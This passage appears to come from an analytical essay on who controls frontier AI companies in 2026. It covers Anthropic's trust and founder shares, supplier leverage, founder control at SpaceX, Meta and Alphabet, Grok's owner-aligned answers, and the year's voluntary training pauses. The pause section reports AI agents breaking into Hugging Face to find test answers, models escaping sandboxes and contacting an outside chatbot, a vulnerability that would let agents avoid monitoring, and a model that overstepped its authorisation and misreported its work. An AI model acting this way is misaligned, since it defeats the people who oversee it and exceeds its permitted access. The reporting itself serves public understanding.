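Existing trustees, not shareholders, appoint new trustees by majority vote. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit, so the trustees can presumably remove a colleague by not renewing the appointment. The public has no role in these decisions, and courts and governments ordinarily have none either.

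Anthropic's management has some influence over the choice of trustees. In January 2026 Anthropic said the trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic", and the prospectus requires them to give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, a founder. KSL reports that Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board. The trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board is therefore the legal reason a founder can sit on the committee. Advance notice gives her a chance to object to a new trustee, but not a veto.

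The trust has five places, and four trustees held office at the time of the listing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October

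Half the trustees had therefore served for less than six months. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic had announced in January, was no longer a trustee.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its membership has moved in that direction since 2023, when the trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of an AI alignment research organisation (TheWrap, *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). None of the four trustees at the time of the listing is known for work in that field. Generalists may be good at choosing directors, which is the trust's main job, but they will find it harder to tell whether the company's researchers are right that a model is safe.

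### What happens when founders leave

The founders' majority would end if too few of them remained. If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them (International Business Times, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The process takes about a year and a half from the day the number falls below three. Four of the seven founders could leave without triggering it, and the remaining three would control the Class F share.

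CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* earlier reported that founders must keep a minimum number of shares to count. If they can give away 98% of their holdings, as Lichtenberg reports, doing so would leave each with about $400 million of stock at the offer price.

Once the Class F share is gone, the trust would still elect four directors, while holders of Class A shares would elect the other three and decide general matters. At the same time, the board would split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so that only about a third of the seats came up for election each year. KSL points out that large American companies have mostly abandoned such staggered boards because annual elections make directors more responsive to shareholders.

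### Whether the founders can override the trust

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees, acting together, overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust keeps its board majority only as long as they tolerate it.

Delaware law ordinarily makes that hard. Directors must approve a change to the charter before shareholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the directors. A class of stock also normally gets a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share. The founders' 50.1% doesn't overcome either obstacle, so they would need a clause that specifically allows the change.

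Anthropic's original design for the trust included such a clause, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Fortune discussed it as a "kill switch". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

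The current rules are compatible with Mowshowitz's reading. Libnanews reports that the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment. Employees hold Class E stock, which has no economic value, votes on only a few matters and disappears together with the founders' share. Infobae, writing before the listing, said Class E was meant to break ties on certain decisions. A rule requiring Class F and Class E to agree before anyone could change the trust would explain all this, but so would several other rules. The general descriptions of Class E and Class T don't confirm the override, so it remains Mowshowitz's interpretation.

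The details would matter most if the trust tried to remove a popular chief executive. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, almost the whole staff threatened to resign unless the board did. Anthropic's employees could achieve the same result without resigning if they hold a deciding vote, and could still leave if they don't.

Anthropic's staff also have money at stake. The Tech Portal reports that they could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. The price of those holdings now changes every day. Class A shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $88.91 the next day, a fall of 20%. Market investors cannot outvote the founders, so none can use such a fall to take over the company. But a long decline could make it harder to keep researchers, so the public listing has given financial markets a new way to influence Anthropic.

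The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that she could imagine an OpenAI-style crisis there. The company's main protection may be that the trust must act through directors, which gives everyone more time to talk. OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman within minutes because the same few people held all the legal power.

### The reasons for shielding Anthropic, and the critics

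Anthropic told investors that its founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It also warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their short-term and long-term financial interests. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He announced the pause in releases eleven days later.

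This is a good reason to keep investors from choosing the whole board, but a weaker one for the Class F share, because the trust already had a majority of the directors. Without Class F, public shareholders could have elected three directors who wanted faster releases, and the trust's four could have outvoted them. The founders' share adds control over votes the trust doesn't take part in, such as those on investors' proposals. It also stops outside shareholders from forming a majority to change the company's rules, which may protect the trust as long as the founders want to keep it.

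The Guardrails Alliance called the arrangement a "power grab". The founders did gain power. Each owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to Infobae, and Anthropic had to ask its shareholders in September to approve the new share class. But the founders gained this power from investors, whom Anthropic consulted, and people who bought shares in November could read the terms first. Anthropic did not consult people who own no shares but are affected by what it builds.

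Specialists in corporate governance usually worry about whether anyone can remove the people in charge. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, raised this problem with Fortune, citing the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company, it left the brand's social mission to an independent board. After that board decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever holdings. Fried called the arrangement "ill-considered" because the directors could damage Unilever as much as they liked and Unilever could not easily remove them.

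Anthropic's trustees are independent in much the same way. A supermajority override would answer Fried's objection, but it would also let shareholders remove the trustees' power just when caution became expensive. Without an override, the trust would be a stronger check on investors, but bad trustees could stay as long as they kept reappointing one another.

In his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, Michael Hiltzik has the opposite worry. He thinks Anthropic designed the founders' control to be impregnable, and finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had lost their commitment to safety. He also recalls Google's early motto, "Don't be evil", and the privacy charges American regulators brought against the company seven years after it listed. Anthropic's stated purpose is more than a motto, because its directors have a legal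 duty to weigh it. But only shareholders can sue over that duty, so Hiltzik is right that much depends on trusting the seven founders.

According to UA.News, Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might differ from those of other shareholders and from one another. An investor who prefers quick profits and a member of the public who fears a reckless release both have to hope that any conflict is resolved in their favor.

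### What suppliers and lenders can do without votes

Anthropic sold $26 billion of stock privately at the same time as its public offering. The buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven were already selling chips or computing capacity to Anthropic. They all received Class N shares, which carry no general votes, and their influence comes from contracts instead.

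GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that invested in Anthropic, published an announcement that shows the scale. Anthropic had agreed to take up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. Either amount would match the largest data centre that Belfield expected anyone to need for a training run in 2030. Hiltzik lists what Anthropic had promised to pay its main providers:

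| Supplier | Committed payments | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | $120.5 billion | Trains competing models |
| Google | $114.5 billion | Owns 13.4%, sells access to Claude, trains competing models |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Owns 14.6%, sells access to Claude, main cloud provider |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Bought shares in the private sale, sells access to Claude |

Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity whether it uses it or not. By November its purchase and lease commitments had reached about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to Zinner, $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after 30 September. If Anthropic pays at an even rate, about $8 billion falls due during any six-week delay to a new model.

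A supplier with a contract like this gets paid during a pause, so it has little need to threaten anyone. The pressure comes from Anthropic's own finances. At the end of September the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it expected to keep about $117 billion from the two share sales. Together, these sums would cover the coming year's commitments about three and a half times, but only 28% of total commitments. Spread evenly over ten years, the total would come to about $90 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, and it made an operating loss of $567 million.

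Anthropic can therefore afford a pause of several months much more easily than several years without growth. Whoever elects the directors, they have to find customers for all that capacity, resell some of it, renegotiate the contracts, or raise more money. The founders signed these contracts while they had considerable freedom from shareholders, so they are partly responsible for this financial pressure.

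Some of Anthropic's suppliers also lend to it or invest in it. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions. It provided $10 billion of this by buying shares in the private sale, and Anthropic can request the other $10 billion later. AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock, originally on the condition that Anthropic take delivery of its chips and put them to use. AMD has now paid half of that early, and the rest depends on later deliveries.

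Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts also cover what happens if Anthropic fails to pay rent. These clauses hardly matter as long as the company has plenty of cash. In a crisis, a supplier that could cut off capacity would have more power over Anthropic's next decision than any holder of Class A shares. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

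Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have influence over Anthropic because they bring it many of its customers. About 48% of its revenue, or roughly $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, comes through partners' cloud marketplaces, where those partners also sell competing models. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* adds that the five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. A partner could favour its own models by giving them better prices or more prominent placement, without breaking any contract with Anthropic.

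The suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Amazon's stake was worth about $160 billion at the offer price, more than Anthropic has promised to pay it for computing, so Amazon would lose heavily if it drove Anthropic into bankruptcy. Anthropic can also run its models on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, which makes it harder for any one of them to coerce it. But moving a large workload takes time, and spare capacity on this scale is scarce. The suppliers all benefit if Anthropic survives and grows. They might support a short delay that prevented a disaster, because a disaster would hurt their own shares, but they have much less reason to support a long halt that protected people outside the company and left expensive data centres without a paying tenant.

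## SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet: AI under founders' control

Anthropic's founders share power with a trust, and a foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Three other large AI developers have no such body. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which makes the Grok models; Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta; and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Alphabet, Google's parent company. All three companies have Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and the founders own most of them.

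SpaceX entered the AI business in February 2026 by buying Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. xAI had bought the social network X a year earlier, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026). When SpaceX listed in June 2026, public investors could buy shares in a single company with rocket, satellite internet, social network and frontier AI businesses, but Musk would control it.

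### Who has the votes

The last column of the table returns to the earlier example of a reckless release that destroys $40 billion of a company's value.

| Company | Founders | Votes | Shares | Founders' part of a $40 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk | 82% | about 46% | $18 billion |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | about 61% | about 13% | $5 billion |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | 53% | about 11% | $4 billion |

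The figures for Musk follow from the share counts in SpaceX's amended prospectus, *S-1/A#2*. Those for Zuckerberg follow from Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), since he owns nearly all of Meta's Class B shares. The founders' economic stake in Alphabet is less certain because they also own non-voting shares. The estimate of 11% comes from a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

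Musk has the most power of the four founders, but he would also lose the most money if SpaceX did badly. Page and Brin partly check each other. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide.

Musk's voting power can grow even if he buys no shares, because Class B shares generally turn into one-vote shares when their owners sell them. The number of Class B shares fell from about 5.70 billion at the listing to 5.33 billion in mid-October, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Musk had agreed with the underwriters not to sell for a year. If he kept all his shares, he had about 86% of the votes by October.

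Musk could also sell almost his whole stake and still control the board. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as any Class B share exists. Based on the October figures, other people owned about 115 million of these shares. If Musk kept 116 million and sold everything else, he would own less than 1% of SpaceX and still choose most of its directors, though he would lose his majority on other matters. Anthropic's Class F share, which has no economic rights, separates control from economic ownership only slightly more.

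SpaceX's directors cannot fire Musk the way OpenAI's board could fire Sam Altman. Only a vote of the Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), overseers of investment funds complained that he can lose his job only if he votes against himself. In 2025 Musk told Tesla investors that he wanted more votes at that company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy" (Mint, *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*).

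### What other shareholders can do

At Meta and Alphabet, outside shareholders can put proposals to a vote but cannot pass any that the founders oppose. ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious investors, published a calculation that a 2025 proposal about hate on Meta's platforms won over 46% of the votes once Zuckerberg's were excluded. Other shareholders asked Meta in 2026 to adopt one vote per share and publish results separately for each class of shares. The board opposed both in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), arguing that the share structure lets it focus on the long term. A similar proposal at Alphabet in June won about 31% of the vote, or an estimated 96% when insiders' votes are excluded.

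SpaceX's shareholders have fewer options, partly because Texas, where the company is incorporated, rewrote its corporate law in 2025. Under the new law and SpaceX's own bylaws:

- Shareholders who want to put a proposal to a vote need at least 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. They must hold them for six months and solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. Nobody can meet that last condition without approaching Musk.
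- Shareholders also need 3% of the company to sue its directors on its behalf.
- They must bring nearly all disputes to a specialised Texas court, or to arbitration if that court cannot hear the case. They cannot join together in a class action or ask for a jury.
- To win a claim against a director, they must prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

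At Tesla, by contrast, a man with nine shares sued over Musk's 2018 pay package and persuaded a Delaware judge to cancel it, although a higher court later reinstated it. Ann Lipton, a law professor, told Mint that SpaceX was "essentially closing off every possible avenue" for shareholders to have influence. SpaceX shareholders who dislike the terms can still sell their shares.

Some of the rules may not survive in court. SpaceX told investors that a federal judge had upheld a similar 3% threshold at another Texas company, but that parts of its own arrangement were untested. *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that lawyers expect challenges. They also think the ban on class actions could backfire by leaving SpaceX with an impractical number of separate arbitration cases.

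In October 2026 Musk called a merger of SpaceX and Tesla a "good idea", and SpaceX's board formed a special committee to evaluate one (Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*). Under the Texas rules, SpaceX can ask a court at the start to confirm that the committee's members are independent. If the court does so, anyone who later disputes their independence would need new facts.

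Delaware, where Meta and Alphabet are incorporated, also loosened its rules for controlling shareholders in March 2025. If a founder sold his own start-up to a company he controlled, the safest way to protect the deal from a lawsuit used to be to get approval from both an independent committee and the other shareholders. Now either is enough, unless the founder is taking the company private. Delaware also limited which internal documents shareholders can demand.

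Supporters said the changes made the law more predictable. Renta (2025) calls the changes part of a race to the bottom in *Who Will Control AI?* and notes that Musk and Zuckerberg had threatened to incorporate their companies elsewhere. She overstates the founders' power at Alphabet by saying that Page and Brin hold 90% of the votes, but states do compete for companies in this way.

None of these laws stops an injured member of the public from suing over a dangerous product. But shareholder lawsuits can force companies to hand over emails and board papers. Without such lawsuits, people outside SpaceX may find it harder to learn how its directors handled a safety problem.

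### How an owner's opinions reached Grok

Musk controls xAI, and in 2025 its chatbot, Grok, seemed to give his political opinions special weight. Like other chatbots, Grok has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company adds before the user's question. An employee can change it in minutes without retraining the model.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about baseball or television. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often claimed that white farmers there faced genocide. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions and evaded the company's review process. It promised to publish the system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

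xAI did not say who had made the change, and there is no public evidence that Musk ordered it. It was the second such incident that year. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI executive had blamed an employee who acted without approval. At the least, one person inside the company could change what Grok told millions of people.

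In July, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about abortion, immigration or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking Grok a one-line question about which side it supported in that conflict. He found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt, and guessed that the model had inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that his views mattered.

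xAI's explanation was similar. It said that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that it had none of its own and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If this account is right, nobody had to order the model to defer to its owner.

Both incidents may have been accidents, but Musk has also openly had Grok's answers changed. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects. *The New York Times*, which reported this exchange in September, also put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right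 on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third.

A chatbot with its owner's politics is far less dangerous than the secretly loyal military AI that Davidson and colleagues describe. Users caught Grok 4 deferring to its owner's views because it displayed its searches, and they could switch to another chatbot. If xAI had trained the same deference into the model so that no search was needed, users would have had much more trouble detecting it. Publishing system prompts would not have revealed it, because training changes the model's weights.

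### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google could have had something like Anthropic's trust. When it bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained promises of an ethics board and a ban on military use as part of the deal. They then spent years trying to make the laboratory legally independent while Google continued to fund it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a structure like those of nonprofits because they believed no single company should control such powerful AI.

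Google refused, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. DeepMind had little to bargain with. It had lost £477 million in 2019, and Google had written off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. Its founders had also sold their shares, so the main threat they had left was to resign. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, agreed on a trust while they still controlled their company.

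In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. The combined laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, has great influence but reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Page and Brin can together replace the board that appoints Pichai. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. The directors of an independent DeepMind could have refused military work without asking Google's permission, though independence might not have prevented the change, since DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers.

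### What founder control does to a company's value

Economists have mostly asked whether multi-class shares benefit investors. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick examined American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. They found that companies were worth more when insiders had a larger economic stake and less when insiders had more votes. They repeated the analysis using characteristics that predict whether a company has two classes of shares, such as having a person's name in its name, because companies that choose this structure may differ in other ways. The estimates were similar but less certain.

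By this measure, investors should worry more about Zuckerberg than about Musk. Zuckerberg's voting power exceeds his ownership stake by about 47 percentage points, and Musk's by about 36.

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) found in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* that as the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake widened, chief executives earned more and managers more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value.

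A company's age matters too. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that dual-class companies were worth more than similar single-class ones when they listed, but that this premium disappeared after roughly six to nine years. Kim and Michaely found in *Sticking Around Too Long?* that older dual-class companies had lower margins, innovated less and were less productive than their single-class counterparts. The early premium is disputed, since Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) found in *What's in a Vote?* that dual-class companies traded at lower prices from the day they listed.

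Sunset clauses are meant to limit the later costs by ending the extra votes after a fixed period or an event such as the founder's death. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared 157 dual-class companies that had listed over the previous fifteen years. Seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent extra votes were worth significantly less than those with sunset clauses. Founders who accept a sunset may be better managers, so the clause may not explain the whole difference. Kim and Michaely found most existing sunset clauses ineffective and preferred ones based on a company's age or on a regular vote by the other shareholders. The proposals at Meta and Alphabet were for a phase-out within about seven years.

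These averages do not describe the big technology companies well. Alphabet listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, and both have made their shareholders very rich. The index company MSCI calculated in 2018 that giving less weight to companies whose shares carry unequal votes would have lowered investors' returns by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2007 and 2017.

Even a perfect study of shareholder value, though, would be of limited use in deciding who should control transformative AI. In the data, a founder who raised the share price by skipping safety tests and putting outsiders at risk could look like a better manager than one who delayed a profitable model to protect the public. The studies are also of ordinary companies, which could not cause the kind of catastrophe that people fear from AI.

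Grok has already harmed people who were neither customers nor shareholders. Around the start of 2026, users of X used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations, before xAI tightened its restrictions. The women and children had no vote in the company, and would still have had none if every share carried one vote.

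### Freedom to lose money

The best case for founder control is that a founder can accept years of losses for a distant goal. SpaceX was founded in 2002, but its internet business did not make a sustained profit until 2023, even before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs. In 2025 that business earned $4.4 billion from operations, while the AI business lost $6.4 billion. By August 2026 SpaceX's shares had fallen by about half from their June peak, and investors were worried about AI spending. A chief executive without Musk's votes might have had to cut that spending, but Musk defended it, promising that it would raise SpaceX's annual revenue to a trillion dollars by 2030 (Boston 25 News' *SpaceX posts loss in first report as a public company*).

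Zuckerberg has used the same freedom at Meta to fund Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual-reality and smart-glasses division. The division accounted for about 18% of the company's costs in 2025, or $21 billion. A founder with that freedom could also delay a dangerous model by six months without asking fund managers who might be judged on this quarter's results.

But Musk and Zuckerberg can just as easily ignore investors who want more safety testing, and spend the money on building AI faster instead. They cannot ignore lenders, though. SpaceX had a $20 billion loan due in September 2027, so Musk will have to repay it or persuade lenders to extend it, however many votes he controls.

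## The pauses of 2026: what companies did under competitive pressure

Musk and Zuckerberg have enough votes to hold back a dangerous model whatever it costs their shareholders, but the best-documented delays of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those delays allow a test of the common premise that markets punish restraint. If it is true, a company that slows down should lose customers to competitors with newer models, and investors should sell its shares or refuse to fund it.

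### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause AI development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic had committed to pausing if those safeguards were not ready (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). The original text said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

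Version 3.0 of the policy has no such commitment. Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) did not mention the pause commitment, but it explained why it thought the old policy had become unworkable. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company could not provide some of the safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation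 RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

That last point explains why Anthropic could not promise the safeguards, but a company can stop training without anyone's help. If the safeguards are impossible, though, the pause has no end, and competitors carry on in the meantime. So the argument for dropping the commitment depends mainly on competition.

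The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish safety goals, which are not binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

People disagree about whether the old promise ever bound Anthropic. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at the company, points out that the policy always allowed revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One reader replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Either way, Anthropic could change it without anyone else's consent, and by July the policy had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version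 3.4* (2026).

### From the Hugging Face break-in to a shelved model

On 21 July OpenAI said that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. The agents had been looking for answers to a test, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but the agents had carried it out without being asked. Other companies then searched their own systems. Anthropic found that its agents had also escaped from a test environment, and Google and Meta reported similar cases.

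OpenAI halted some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) links the halt to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, and reports that OpenAI moved resources into safety. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

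In September another OpenAI model escaped from a secure environment, reached the internet and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to resume training the one that had escaped. It resumed training the others on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

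OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what kind of work it had done.

Each company made these decisions itself, and no regulator ordered any of them.

| What the company held back | How long | What outsiders could check | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement-learning training, August | Two weeks | Little beyond OpenAI's own account | Undisclosed |
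| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, August | Several weeks | Little beyond Anthropic's own account | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | Two outside groups reviewed its internal systems, but not all the repairs | One abandoned model, other costs undisclosed |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Open-ended | Whether the model was on sale | Lost sales, amount undisclosed |

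In October the two outside groups, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

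OpenAI's revenue kept growing quickly despite the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept launching products. Each released a new model on 22 September, and Anthropic released another six days later.

### What employees and Amodei asked for

Pressure to slow down also came from inside the companies. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, according to a copy of the signatory list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had saved their chief executive's job by threatening to resign, so a company would be unwise to ignore several hundred of its own staff.

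Amodei took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over large parts of the internet. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

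1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to admitting the embedded evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would admit them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not by itself reduce the danger in Cotra's scenario, where a company keeps its best models for itself.

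American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that this might prevent AI companies from agreeing to pause, even if they could verify the pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes similar worries inside the companies and notes that Anthropic had asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination they would permit. Companies may therefore need the government's help to slow down together, even if they all want to.

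International agreement looked even harder to reach. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month, though, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### What Anthropic told investors

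Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company also told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was part of staying at the frontier.

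Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. The September essay had the same limits, so Anthropic's promises to the public and to investors were consistent.

But the two documents are hard to reconcile on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes it the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company will lose to its rivals without it.

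### What has happened since October

Anthropic went slightly further on its own in November. It had already disclosed in the prospectus that it had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a new model. The delay was to last more than a month while the company improved its protection against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described what appears to be the same delay, now at least six weeks, as a step towards pacing.

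Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model.

A rough calculation gives an idea of what six weeks might cost. Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. If growth continued at that rate and a delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue in the next quarter would be lower by

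1 − 1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 16%,

or nearly $4 billion. This is probably too high, because older models also win new customers, but it could be too low if customers left for good. Anthropic's cash would cover such a loss many times over.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier. During that time it will not use the model to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If the dangerous phase of self-improvement takes six generations of models, which he considers an optimistic assumption, Anthropic's waiting periods would add 84 days in total, and Amodei's proposed law would add 12 to 18 months.

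METR began assessing Anthropic after an agreement in October, and reported in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Outsiders could not have learned this from the models on sale. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

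### Did markets punish restraint?

The year's events could mean that companies can hold back under market pressure, or that they held back only briefly, after public incidents and on terms they set themselves. OpenAI's pauses in August and September are weak evidence for either reading, because a short halt after an embarrassing break-in is likely under both.

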